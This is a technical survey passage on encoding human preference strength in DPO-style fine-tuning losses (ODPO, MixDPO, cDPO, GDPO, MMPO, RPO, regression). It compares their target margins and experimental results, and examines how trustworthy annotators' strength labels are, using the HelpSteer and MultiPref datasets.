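Annotators in the study stated amounts for better responses but didn't actually pay them. Whitfill and Slocum reply that experimental economists often find no major difference between the amounts people state and the amounts they give when real money is at stake. Exaggerating every amount by the same factor would do no harm, since only the ratios between amounts matter. Exaggeration that varied with the topic would distort the margins, for example if people named large sums for safety problems because that seemed the responsible answer. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that people often construct preferences on the spot from cues in the question, and a request for a price is such a cue.

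A dollar also means more to some people than to others. Whitfill and Slocum therefore divide each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation, so that everyone's amounts have the same spread. This removes differences in wealth, but it also removes real differences in how much people care.

The theorem assumes one coherent preference. Whitfill and Slocum interpret this preference as the developer's, so they say they don't face the problem of combining preferences across people. Yet their amounts come from five people who often disagreed about which response was better. Treating these amounts as measurements of one developer's preference requires assuming that the disagreements are errors and not differences in values.

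### Strength as a distribution

*MixDPO* starts from the opposite assumption, that people differ in how strongly they prefer things and that training should model the variation. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, borrow the mixed logit model, which economists use when people respond differently to the same price or travel time. In DPO, beta determines how sharply the predicted preference responds to the log-ratio gap $h$. MixDPO makes beta random and averages the prediction over its distribution $p$:

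$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MixDPO}} = -\log \mathbb{E}_{\beta\sim p}\big[\sigma(\beta h)\big].$$

Training adjusts the distribution along with the model, using only the usual labels. Imai and colleagues tried a log-normal distribution, which they approximated with 16 random samples per update, and a gamma distribution, for which they derived an exact formula.

Suppose beta is 0.02 or 0.18 with equal probability, which gives the usual average of 0.1. When the model ranks the chosen response far below the rejected one ($h = -20$), MixDPO's gradient with respect to $h$ is about a quarter the size of DPO's. Someone with a sharp preference would rarely choose a response ranked so low, so the formula gives more weight to the possibility that the preference was weak.

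However, MixDPO uses one distribution for all pairs. Two pairs with the same gap get the same push, even if the responses in one differ in a dose and those in the other differ in a comma, so MixDPO doesn't make margins follow the intensity of individual preferences. Beta is also ambiguous, since a high value could mean that annotators care a great deal or that they judge consistently.

Imai and colleagues acknowledge that their model covers differences in how strongly people respond to a shared idea of quality, but not disagreement about what quality is. In their opening example, one response to a question about whether companies should use AI to screen job applicants emphasizes efficiency, and another emphasizes fairness. If some people care only about efficiency and others only about fairness, the model can represent their opposite choices only as noise.

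They tested the method on PRISM and Community Alignment, two datasets designed to include diverse annotators, and on Anthropic's dialogue data. The table gives win rates against a model with only supervised fine-tuning, judged by GPT-4 Turbo on 425 prompts per dataset.

| Dataset | Model | DPO | MixDPO, log-normal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Pythia 2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
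| PRISM | Llama 3.2 1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment | Pythia 2.8B | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment | Llama 3.2 1B | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| Anthropic | Pythia 2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| Anthropic | Llama 3.2 1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

The largest gains came with Pythia on the two diverse datasets, while the gamma version lost 11 and 17 points on Anthropic's data. In the fuller results in the paper's appendix, DPO scored 58.7% with Pythia on PRISM, which cuts the gamma version's lead to about five points. In those results, a log-normal distribution kept fixed during training scored 63.5%, while a learned log-normal distribution scored 61.0% at the setting Imai and colleagues recommend. It is therefore unclear how much the model gains from learning how preference strength varies.

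MixDPO also widened the average gap in log-probability between preferred and rejected responses for annotators of different ages, genders and education levels. But a wider gap doesn't show that the model matches how strongly those people felt.

### Comparing intensities between people

Even a developer who knew every annotator's intensities would have to combine them into one margin for each pair. If Ana prefers response A by 3 units and Ben prefers response B by 2, the total favours A. But the unit on each person's scale is arbitrary. Ben's numbers would describe his preferences equally well if they were all doubled, and then the total would favour B.

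Social choice theory studies how to combine individual preferences into collective decisions. Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, such as respecting unanimous preferences and having no dictator. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Amartya Sen showed that the impossibility remains when each person has a cardinal scale but the scales have no common unit. With a common unit, a rule that adds up everyone's welfare becomes possible. So averaging intensities is justified only if they are comparable between people.

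Graded labels partly avoid the problem Arrow's theorem raises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* explains that ranking options by their median grade can satisfy versions of Arrow's conditions adapted to grades, provided everyone uses the same grades. But grades such as "good" and "terrible" generally carry no cardinal information, so they can help a developer order options but not determine how many units of margin separate them.

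Dividing each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation can create a common unit. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* defends a rule with the same effect, equal variance, arguing that it gives everyone an equal say, and prefers it to the older rule of setting each person's worst option at 0 and best at 1. But one annotator may name small sums because she is poor, and another because he finds most differences trivial. Equal variance scales up both annotators' amounts, although only hers understate the strength of her preferences. The result also depends on who judges which pairs. An annotator who sees mostly medical questions may give widely varying amounts, which the division would then shrink relative to everyone else's. Assigning pairs at random would reduce this problem.

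Developers can't avoid comparing the strength of different people's preferences by collecting only ordinal labels. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that groups with different average rewards can produce identical choice frequencies. Suppose a third of people prefer A by 10 units and almost always choose it, while the rest prefer B by 1.1 units and choose it 75% of the time. A wins half of all comparisons, so the best DPO margin is zero, as it would be if everyone were indifferent. Yet A is better by 2.6 units on average. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes pooled preference training as a hidden rule for combining people's welfare, and notes that DPO includes no theory of whose preferences count.

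Gölz and colleagues measure how much average utility such a rule can lose. They define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the trained model's average utility, in the worst case. Each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a parameter $s$ sets how strongly differences in utility affect their choices. When each person makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about $s/2$. At $s = 10$, the best model could give people about five times as much utility on average as the trained model in the worst case. For RLHF and DPO, distortion is at least about $s$ without a KL constraint and can grow exponentially in $s$ with one.

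These bounds describe the worst populations the theory allows. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues) analyses RLHF with a cap on rewards and reaches a milder conclusion. RLHF can come close to the best average utility when the training responses have the same distribution as the starting model's outputs. If the distributions differ, the loss in utility is moderate unless the difference is large.

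Collecting richer feedback could reduce the uncertainty without requiring people to name amounts of money. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify how preferences vary across a population. How long someone takes to choose may also carry information about the intensity of their preference.

The developer must still decide how to combine different people's intensities. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half of the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, so a margin based on average intensity would be zero. A rule that multiplies people's utilities favours the first response, so it would give that response a positive margin over the second.

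## How can preference strength be written into the loss?

The DPO loss on a pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the implicit reward margin. A developer who has a number for the strength of each preference can subtract it from $m$ inside the logistic function, multiply the whole loss by it, convert it to a label between 0 and 1, or use it as the target value for $m$. The same number can lead to very different margins depending on which method the developer uses.

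The push on a pair, $-dL/dm$, measures how strongly a training step raises the margin. For DPO it is $\sigma(-m)$, which starts at 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as the margin grows. A loss has a finite target margin if its push reaches zero at some margin and turns negative beyond it.

### An offset inside the logistic function

Developers used offsets in reward models before anyone added them to DPO. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, describe how Meta trained the reward models for Llama 2 by subtracting an amount from the reward difference that depended on the annotator's rating. Amini and colleagues applied the idea to DPO. Their method, DPO with an offset (ODPO), has the loss and push

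$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ODPO}} = -\log\sigma(m-\Delta), \qquad \text{push} = \sigma(\Delta - m).$$

At a margin of 1, the push is 0.27 with no offset, 0.38 with an offset of 0.5 and 0.73 with an offset of 2. A pair with a large offset therefore keeps a strong push for longer.

The derivation extends the Gumbel account of the Bradley–Terry model, with implicit rewards in place of true ones. The difference between the two noisy rewards follows a logistic distribution centred on $m$, so the probability that it exceeds a threshold $t$ is $\sigma(m-t)$. DPO sets $t=0$, while ODPO sets $t=\Delta$ and maximizes the probability that the chosen response's noisy reward exceeds the rejected response's by at least $\Delta$.

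ODPO maximizes the probability that the noisy difference is at least $\Delta$, so a larger margin always reduces its loss, $-\log\sigma(m-\Delta)$. If training instead maximized the likelihood that the noisy difference equals $\Delta$, the loss would be $-\log\sigma(m-\Delta)-\log\sigma(\Delta-m)$, which is lowest at $m=\Delta$.

Amini and colleagues set the offset to $\alpha f(d)$, where $d$ is the difference between the two responses' scores, $f$ is an increasing function and $\alpha$ is a constant. In their main experiments $f$ is the natural logarithm and $\alpha$ is 1. The loss then simplifies to $\log(1 + d\,e^{-m})$, and the push at a margin of zero is $d/(1+d)$.

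| Score difference | Offset | Push at a margin of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −3.00 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.79 | 0.86 |

The offset is negative whenever the scores differ by less than 1, so the pair needs a smaller implicit reward margin than under DPO to reach the same loss. The log-scaled version therefore requires a larger margin for clear preferences, while near-ties have almost no effect on training.

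### How ODPO did in experiments

In the first experiment, Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive movie reviews, with a sentiment classifier supplying the scores. A review the classifier labels negative scores one minus its probability of being negative, and a review it labels positive scores one plus its probability of being positive, so scores lie either between 0 and 0.5 or between 1.5 and 2. Two reviews with the same label differ by at most 0.5 and get an offset of −0.69 or lower, while two with different labels get an offset between 0 and 0.69. The offset therefore mainly separates pairs that differ in sentiment from pairs that don't. It also depends on the classifier's confidence, which isn't quite the same as how positive a review is.

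"Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset" compares models trained at 14 values of beta on their rate of positive reviews and their KL divergence from the reference model. ODPO models made up the entire Pareto front, the set of models that no other model beat on both measures, with 5,000 and 10,000 preference pairs, and 66% of it with 7,500.

The second experiment trained GPT-Neo 2.7B to write less toxic continuations of toxic prompts. With 8,000 or 9,000 preference pairs, DPO barely reduced toxicity, whereas ODPO cut it by almost half. With 10,000 pairs, DPO came close to ODPO, which accounted for 57% of the points on the Pareto front.

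Only the third experiment used human scores. Annotators had rated summaries of Reddit posts on a seven-point scale, so the offset ranged from zero for a one-point difference to 1.79 for a six-point difference. Amini and colleagues trained GPT-J 6B on these pairs and used GPT-4 to compare the resulting summaries of 100 test posts. GPT-4 preferred ODPO's summary to DPO's 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the time as the sampling temperature rose from 0 to 1. Each figure has a standard error of about five points, so only the 62% is more than two standard errors from 50%. The evidence for ODPO is therefore weaker with human ratings than with classifier scores.

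Two ablations on movie reviews help explain the gains. With log scaling, models reached a reward of about 0.8 at a KL divergence of 0.4. With the plain score difference as the offset, they needed a divergence of about 1 to reach the same reward, though they still did better than DPO. The plain difference increases the required margin on every pair, including near-ties, so some of the benefit of log scaling may come from requiring less of a margin on near-ties. In the other ablation, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 tended to increase both the reward and the KL divergence. Lowering $\beta$ has a similar effect, but ODPO did better than DPO across a range of $\beta$ values, so it does more than move the model further from its starting point.

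### Why an offset does not calibrate the margin

With one label per pair, the margin still has no finite target, whatever the offset. Under DPO, a large margin grows roughly as $\log t$, where $t$ is the number of steps, and an offset $\Delta$ raises it to about $\log t + \Delta$. Differences between margins then match differences between offsets, but all the margins keep growing.

Repeated votes give a finite optimum, but not a calibrated one. Suppose 90% of people prefer A to B and every label has an offset of 1. The average loss is

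$$-0.9\log\sigma(m-1) - 0.1\log\sigma(-m-1),$$

which is lowest at a margin of about 3.10, compared with 2.20 without the offset. A margin of 3.10 predicts that 96% of people prefer A. It matches neither the agreement rate nor an intensity of 1.

A second derivation of the offset makes the reason clearer. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, start from the RLHF objective and add a rating $\hat r$ to the reward, multiplied by $\beta/\beta_1$. A smaller $\beta_1$ expresses more trust in the ratings. The usual DPO algebra then produces a loss they call RDPO:

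$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RDPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(m - \frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\,g\right), \qquad m^* = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\,g.$$

Here $g$ is the rating of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The best margin $m^*$ is the log-odds of the votes plus the scaled rating gap, where $p$ is the share of people who prefer A and $g$ is A's rating minus B's. In the example with 90% agreement, a scaled gap of 1 gives a best margin of 3.20, slightly more than ODPO's 3.10. The margins differ because the rating gap changes sign when someone votes for B, whereas the ODPO calculation gave every vote a positive offset.

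Adding votes and ratings together in the margin makes sense if they measure different things, for example if ordinary users vote on which answer they like and a doctor rates medical accuracy. If both measure overall quality, the margin counts it twice.

Viano and colleagues also prove that RDPO has an advantage when data is limited. Known error bounds for methods that use only rankings grow exponentially with the range of possible rewards. RDPO's bound avoids this growth if the rating gaps are close enough to the true reward gaps, even if the ratings themselves are inaccurate.

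### A weight outside the logistic function

A weight multiplies the loss instead of shifting the margin:

$$\mathcal{L} = -w\log\sigma(m), \qquad \text{push} = w\,\sigma(-m).$$

With one label per pair, the target margin is still infinite. If many people judge a pair and all their votes have the same weight, the target is still the log-odds of the agreement rate. The weight changes only how fast the margin approaches the target.

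When training stops early, the speed at which a margin grows affects its final size. By the same approximation as for offsets, a large margin after $t$ steps is roughly $\log(wt)$, so a pair with a weight of 5 ends with a margin about 1.6 larger than a pair with a weight of 1. Once margins are large, an offset of $\Delta$ therefore has nearly the same effect as a weight of $e^\Delta$, and ODPO's log-scaled offset has nearly the same effect as weighting each pair by its score difference.

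Weights can also change the best margin, if votes on the same pair have different weights. With weight $w_A$ on votes for A and $w_B$ on votes for B, it becomes

$$m^* = \log\frac{p\,w_A}{(1-p)\,w_B}.$$

In the earlier case, 60 people find A slightly smoother and 40 find it offensive. If each mild vote has weight 1 and each offended vote has weight 3, the best margin is $\log(60/120)$, or −0.69, which favors B. Weighting has the same effect when a model must give many similar pairs one shared margin.

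The formula works with any kind of preference strength. Weighting votes by annotator confidence makes doubtful votes count less, while weighting them by intensity lets a few strong preferences outweigh many weak ones. In both cases the best margin is the log-odds of the weighted votes, which no longer matches the agreement rate.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* includes a weighted version of IPO that multiplies the squared loss by $(2q-1)^2$, where $q$ is the estimated probability that people prefer the chosen response. A pair with $q = 0.9$ gets a weight of 0.64 and a pair with $q = 0.6$ gets 0.04, so the stronger preference counts 16 times as much, but both pairs have the same target margin.

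### Soft labels

A soft label splits a pair's loss between the two possible answers:

$$\mathcal{L} = -q\log\sigma(m) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-m), \qquad \text{push} = q-\sigma(m), \qquad m^* = \log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

This loss is the average DPO loss over many votes, with the label $q$ in place of the share of votes, so the target margins are the same, 0.405 for a label of 0.6 and 2.197 for a label of 0.9. If a margin exceeds its target, gradient descent lowers it.

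Eric Mitchell proposed this loss in 2023 as conservative DPO (cDPO). In the simplest version, the developer picks one value of $q$ for the whole dataset to allow for mislabelled pairs, a technique called label smoothing. With $q$ at 0.9, every pair has a target margin of 2.197, so the margins are finite but don't track the strength of individual preferences. To make them do so, each pair needs its own value of $q$.

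*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* defines these labels as estimates of the agreement rate, which a developer could get by polling several people. Its experiments instead use an AI rater, Google's PaLM 2-L, which is given the prompt and both responses. The label is the probability the model assigns to the answer "(1)" relative to "(2)", averaged over both orders of presentation. This measures a single rater's confidence, so it estimates the agreement rate only if that confidence reflects how much people would agree.

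The same paper proposes a different use for the labels, geometric DPO (GDPO). It replaces the probability of each response with a weighted geometric average of both, $\pi(y_1)^q\,\pi(y_2)^{1-q}$ for the preferred response $y_1$ and the reverse for the other. After taking logarithms, most of this cancels, leaving

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GDPO}} = -\log\sigma\big((2q-1)\,m\big), \qquad \text{push} = (2q-1)\,\sigma\big(-(2q-1)\,m\big).$$

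With GDPO, the gradient is zero when the label is 0.5. For any higher label it never reaches zero, however large the reward margin grows, so the margin has no finite target. The table compares GDPO with cDPO.

| Margin | cDPO, label 0.6 | GDPO, label 0.6 | cDPO, label 0.9 | GDPO, label 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2.197 | −0.30 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 5 | −0.39 | 0.05 | −0.09 | 0.01 |

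The two losses push equally hard at first, then diverge. Beyond a margin of about 2.9, GDPO pushes the weaker preference harder than the stronger one, because it amounts to DPO with a smaller beta for weaker preferences. A smaller beta lets the log-ratio gap grow further before the push fades. If a model could fit each pair separately and trained for long enough, the weaker preference would end up with the larger margin. Training normally stops well before that, and in the paper's runs GDPO's margins stayed below DPO's.

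The paper nevertheless favors GDPO over cDPO because models trained with it wrote better text, even though cDPO was more accurate on average at predicting which response was preferred. It suggests this is because fitting preferences accurately doesn't guarantee that a model's most probable response is a good one. It illustrates this with a toy problem that has 100 possible actions, a reward that changes linearly from one action to the next, and data concentrated around the 20th and 70th actions. With cDPO, the most probable action had a low reward, while DPO and GDPO moved probability to actions with high rewards.

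But each policy in the toy problem is the data distribution multiplied by the exponential of the learned reward. When the reward is accurate, this is the exact solution to the RLHF objective with beta set to 1. If the most probable action is still poor, the KL penalty is too strong for someone who wants only the top answer, and lowering beta would also help. So inflated margins can make up for a strong penalty, but this doesn't show that accurate margins are wrong.

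Margin matching preference optimization (MMPO), the method of Kim and colleagues, derives the soft label from a difference in quality ratings $g$:

$$q = \sigma(\gamma g), \qquad m^* = \gamma g.$$

Taking the log-odds inverts the logistic function, so the target margin is proportional to the rating gap. With $\gamma$ at 0.3, a nine-point gap gives a label of 0.94 and a target margin of 2.7, and a three-point gap gives a label of 0.71 and a target margin of 0.9.

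Kim and colleagues used UltraFeedback's ratings out of ten, which GPT-4 gave to each response, so they represent intensity as judged by an AI. They also used net votes on Reddit replies, which are closer to popularity. They chose $\gamma$ by its accuracy on validation data, which depends only on which response gets the higher reward. The targets are therefore proportional to the ratings, but their overall scale isn't tied to how often people agree.

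The finite targets restrained the margins. Over three epochs of training a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model on UltraFeedback, DPO's average margin on held-out pairs rose sharply in the third epoch, while its score on MT-Bench fell. MMPO's margin stayed moderate and its score rose. On a collection of existing preference datasets, MMPO's predicted preferences had a calibration error of 0.097, compared with 0.198 for DPO.

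### Regression onto a target gap

The most direct approach is to pick a target $t$ for each pair and penalize the squared distance from it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}(m-t)^2, \qquad \text{push} = t - m, \qquad m^* = t.$$

Whitfill and Slocum's CDPO does this with the amounts that annotators say they would pay. Other methods take the target from a reward model.

Fisch and colleagues call their version reward model distillation. A reward model scores both responses, and training moves the margin towards the difference between the scores. The pair doesn't need a preference label, because swapping the responses reverses the sign of both the margin and the target. They prove that if the data cover every possible response, the policy that minimises this loss also solves the RLHF objective for the same reward. The proof doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model.

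What the target represents depends on how the reward model was trained. A reward model trained on ordinary choices with the Bradley–Terry loss estimates the log-odds of agreement. Distilling from it therefore gives finite targets based on agreement rates, even when each pair has only one label. The targets can represent intensity only if the reward model is trained on data about intensity.

Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, repeat the regression in rounds. In each round the current model $\pi_t$ writes new pairs of responses $y$ and $y'$, a reward function $r$ scores them, and training minimizes

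$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right] - \big[r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big]\right)^2.$$

The factor $1/\eta$ plays the same role as beta. The derivation is the same as for DPO until the prompt's constant cancels, and then it uses the known rewards instead of fitting choices. But the reference is the model from the previous round. If every regression fits exactly, each round multiplies a response's probability by $e^{\eta r}$ and rescales, so after three rounds the log-ratio gap, measured against the starting model, is three times what it was after one. The gaps stay proportional to the reward differences, but they grow with each round, even though each round's target is finite.

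Nvidia developed reward-aware preference optimization (RPO) for its Nemotron-4 340B model. According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), some rejected responses in the training data were only slightly worse than the chosen ones, while others were far worse. DPO widened the implicit reward margin for all of them, so the model "unlearned" good responses that were only narrowly rejected. RPO instead trains the margin to match the difference between the reward model's scores for the two responses, multiplied by a constant $\eta$. Nvidia applied RPO after DPO, in three rounds, each with the previous round's model as the reference.

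This form of RPO minimizes the KL divergence between two predicted preferences, $\sigma(t)$ and $\sigma(m)$, instead of the squared distance. Here $t$ is the scaled score difference and $m$ is the implicit reward margin. The negative gradient with respect to $m$ is $\sigma(t)-\sigma(m)$, the same as for a soft label of $\sigma(t)$. RPO in this form and MMPO are therefore the same loss with different sources for the target.

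*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends RPO into a framework that includes many other methods. In this framework, DPO is the KL version with an infinite target, cDPO sets the target to the log-odds of its label, and IPO is the squared version with the same target for every pair.

The squared and KL versions have the same target but push the margin toward it with different strengths. At a margin of zero, the squared loss produces a push of 2.2 for a target of 2.197 and 4.6 for a target of 4.595, while the KL version produces 0.40 and 0.49. The squared loss therefore gives strong preferences a much larger share of the training. It also enforces large targets more strictly. If the target is 4.6 and the margin reaches 10, the squared loss pushes back with a strength of 5.4 and the KL version with 0.01, because going from 4.6 to 10 changes the predicted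 preference by only one percentage point.

Sun and colleagues tested the KL and squared versions on fixed pairs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. DPO, which ignores the size of the gap, beat the starting model 70.5% of the time, compared with 69.1% for the KL version and 63.3% for the squared version.

Viano and colleagues also combine a choice and a rating in one loss, which they call ML-RDPO:

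$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ML-RDPO}} = -\log\sigma(m) + \frac{(g-m)^2}{2V}.$$

The squared term follows from assuming that rating gaps are normally distributed around the true reward gap with variance $V$, independently of the choices. It gives the margin a finite target, which an offset does not. For a single label and a rating gap of 1, the best margin is 1.23 if $V$ is 1 and 2.10 if $V$ is 10, because a larger $V$ gives the rating less weight. The choice term and the squared term can also use different pairs, so a developer can combine a large set of plain choices with a small set of ratings.

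### When the label or the rating is wrong

Suppose a model has learned from similar pairs that A beats B by a margin of 2.2, but an annotator mistakenly marks B as much better. DPO pushes the model towards B with a force of 0.90. An offset of 2 raises this push only to 0.99, because the offset is inside the logistic function, whose output can't exceed 1. A weight multiplies the push without that limit, so the equivalent weight, $e^2$, raises it to 6.7. One mistaken label with a weight of 9 can cancel nine correct ones with a weight of 1. A soft label of 0.9 for B gives a push of 0.80, and squared regression with the corresponding target gives one of 4.4.

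The losses also differ in how they treat a rating that has the right direction but the wrong size. Suppose three annotators rate the gap at 1, 2 and 9, and the 9 is an exaggeration. Squared regression is minimized at their average, 4. The KL version averages the predicted preferences instead, and its best margin is 1.9, because gaps of 5 and 9 both predict near-certainty. The KL version is therefore less distorted by an exaggerated rating, but it also penalizes the model less for underestimating a gap that really is 9.

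Reward models can average out scattered mistakes across many pairs, but not a bias that all the annotators share. Fisch and colleagues found a partial remedy. They used a reward model instead of people to label pairs of Reddit summaries, then selected training sets in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80% of the time. When longer summaries won half the time or less, contrary to the labeling model's tendency, every version of distillation did better than DPO and IPO. The version that generally did best used five reward models, trained on data with different length biases. It matched the language model's margins to those of whichever reward model fitted them best, with an extra penalty for moving away from the reference model. The best-fitting reward model often had the opposite length bias to the training data.

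The table compares the losses for a pair with one label. For losses without a finite target, the third column gives the best margin over many votes.

| Loss | Input, and the strength it represents | Target margin | Finite with one label? | Effect of a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Choice only | Log-odds of the agreement rate | No | Pushes the wrong way without limit |
| ODPO | Score difference: usually intensity | Above the log-odds when offsets are positive | No | Slightly harder push that lasts longer |
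| RDPO | Rating gap: intensity | Log-odds plus the scaled rating gap | No | Same as ODPO |
| Weighted DPO | Any of the three | Log-odds of the weighted votes | No | Push multiplied by the weight |
| cDPO, one label value for all pairs | Assumed rate of mislabelling | Same for every pair | Yes | Stops at a fixed margin on the wrong side |
| cDPO, a label for each pair | Agreement rate or annotator confidence | Log-odds of the label | Yes | Stops sooner if the label is weak |
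| GDPO | Agreement rate or annotator confidence | None in general | No, unless the label is 0.5 | Weak labels push gently, but without limit |
| MMPO and RPO with KL | Rating or reward gap: intensity, or agreement if the reward model learned from choices | Scaled gap | Yes | Push below 1, stopping at the wrong target |
| Squared regression | Stated payment (intensity) or reward gap (as above) | The gap itself | Yes | Push grows with the size of the error |
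| ML-RDPO | Choice and rating gap: intensity | Somewhat above the rating gap | Yes | A correct rating limits the damage |

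## How much can human strength labels be trusted?

Losses that use preference strength take a number for each pair and treat it as correct. That number usually starts as a box an annotator ticks on a form, and developers often merge several annotators' ticks into one label before training.

### Asking annotators directly

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) measured preference strength in two ways for the same pairs of responses. Annotators first rated each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and four other qualities. They then chose the better response and marked it "slightly better", "better" or "much better". The team coded these grades as 1, 2 and 3, with a minus sign when the first response won. They offered no tie option because they wanted annotators to look closely at small differences. Three to five people judged most pairs.

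The comparison grades had a correlation of 0.90 with the differences in helpfulness ratings, though some of this may come from annotators staying consistent with the ratings they had just given. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Subtracting one rating from the other would turn all those preferences into ties.

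Weak grades also leaned further toward the second response than strong grades did. Annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, and "slightly better" labels account for 3.7 points of that 5.1-point gap. Reading order may be the cause, or better models may have written more of the second responses.

Strength labels also take other forms. MultiPref, a dataset from the Allen Institute for AI, has two grades, slight and significant, and allows ties. Whitfill and Slocum asked for amounts of money. A developer can also ask annotators how confident they are, but Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) note in *Preference Learning with Response Time* that such extra questions take more effort. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) add in *ResponseRank* that people can find it hard to judge their own certainty.

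The same grade can also mean different things to different groups of annotators. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) used the HelpSteer2 grades with more than 6,400 annotators. One company's annotators judged responses to general, science and coding prompts, and their labels clustered around "better" in each direction. Another company's annotators judged responses to prompts in languages other than English, and their labels clustered around zero. The first company may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgments, or the multilingual prompts, which came from older chat logs, may have been easier, so that the responses differed less. A loss that gives "better" the same margin in every language is right only if the difference came from the prompts and not the training.

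### Merging several votes into one label

For both datasets, the Nvidia teams kept the three most similar votes on each pair, averaged them and rounded the result. They dropped a pair if those three votes spanned more than two points. When training reward models, they also left out pairs with a rounded average of zero. In HelpSteer2, 10% of pairs had too wide a span, and 22% had an average of zero.

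These steps greatly increase the measured agreement. HelpSteer2 reports a weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa rose from 0.489 for the raw votes to 0.843 after removing outlying votes and pairs with widely spread votes, and to 0.878 after also removing the zeros. HelpSteer3's figure of 0.890 also describes filtered votes, so it is a poor guide to how often two annotators agree.

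The filter can remove a strong objection. Suppose four people give a pair the grades −3, 1, 2 and 2. The filter keeps 1, 2 and 2, which average 1.67, so the label is "better" and doesn't show that one person found the other response much better.

Averaging all the votes has a different problem. If three people each find A slightly better, their grades are 1, 1 and 1. If two people find A much better and one finds B much better, the grades are 3, 3 and −3. Both averages are 1, so both pairs get the label "slightly better", although nobody thinks the difference in the second pair is slight. If a developer wants the margin to match average intensity, and the three people's scales are comparable, 1 is the right number for both pairs. But for the second pair, it misstates how strongly each person feels and hides that one in three disagrees. The HelpSteer filter would discard that pair, which avoids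 the misleading label but also removes an example of strong disagreement from the data.

### Why annotators disagree

Such pairs are common. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual votes behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including those for the HelpSteer2 pairs that the filter had removed. They called a pair diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless every vote was a tie or a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging.

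They then read samples of these pairs and sorted them by cause. The table gives the most common causes. A pair can have several, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
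| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |

For example, when someone asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, annotators disagreed about whether a 356-word response was better than a 53-word one. Most of the disagreements seem to reflect differences in what people wanted rather than carelessness, but the samples were small, and the researchers agreed only moderately when they independently assigned causes to the disagreements.

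Ordinary reward models don't detect this. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models based on Llama 3 8B, some on the majority label for each pair and some on every individual vote. For held-out MultiPref pairs, the table gives the average predicted preference for whichever response the model scored higher.

| Held-out pairs | Trained on majority labels | Trained on every vote |
|---|---|---|
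| No annotator opposed the majority's choice | 78.6% | 66.9% |
| Diverging | 79.8% | 66.3% |
| Diverging, with significant preferences on both sides | 82.0% | 69.0% |

A model that had learned the agreement rates would give much higher predictions in the first row than in the others. Training on every vote made the model less decisive overall, but it was no less decisive on the pairs that divide people than on other pairs. Small reward gaps were slightly worse than chance at identifying diverging pairs, with an AUROC of 0.438 for the model trained on every vote. The models did not learn which prompts are divisive, at least with about 10,000 pairs, which is evidence against relying on similar pairs to supply the missing votes.

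Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict a mean and a variance for each response's reward. In their scheme, a reward difference below 0.5 in either direction is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference, and anything larger is a significant preference. Suppose the difference between two responses averages 0.5 across annotators. If the standard deviation is 0.3, about half of the annotators call a tie and almost all the rest slightly prefer the first response. If the standard deviation is 2, 31% significantly prefer the first response and 16% the second. An implicit reward margin is a single number, so it can match the average of 0.5 but cannot distinguish these two cases.

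The model with variances picked preferred responses about as accurately as the ordinary ones did. Its AUROC for finding diverging pairs was 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, which is better than chance but too low to identify individual pairs reliably.

### Do strong labels predict what someone else would choose?

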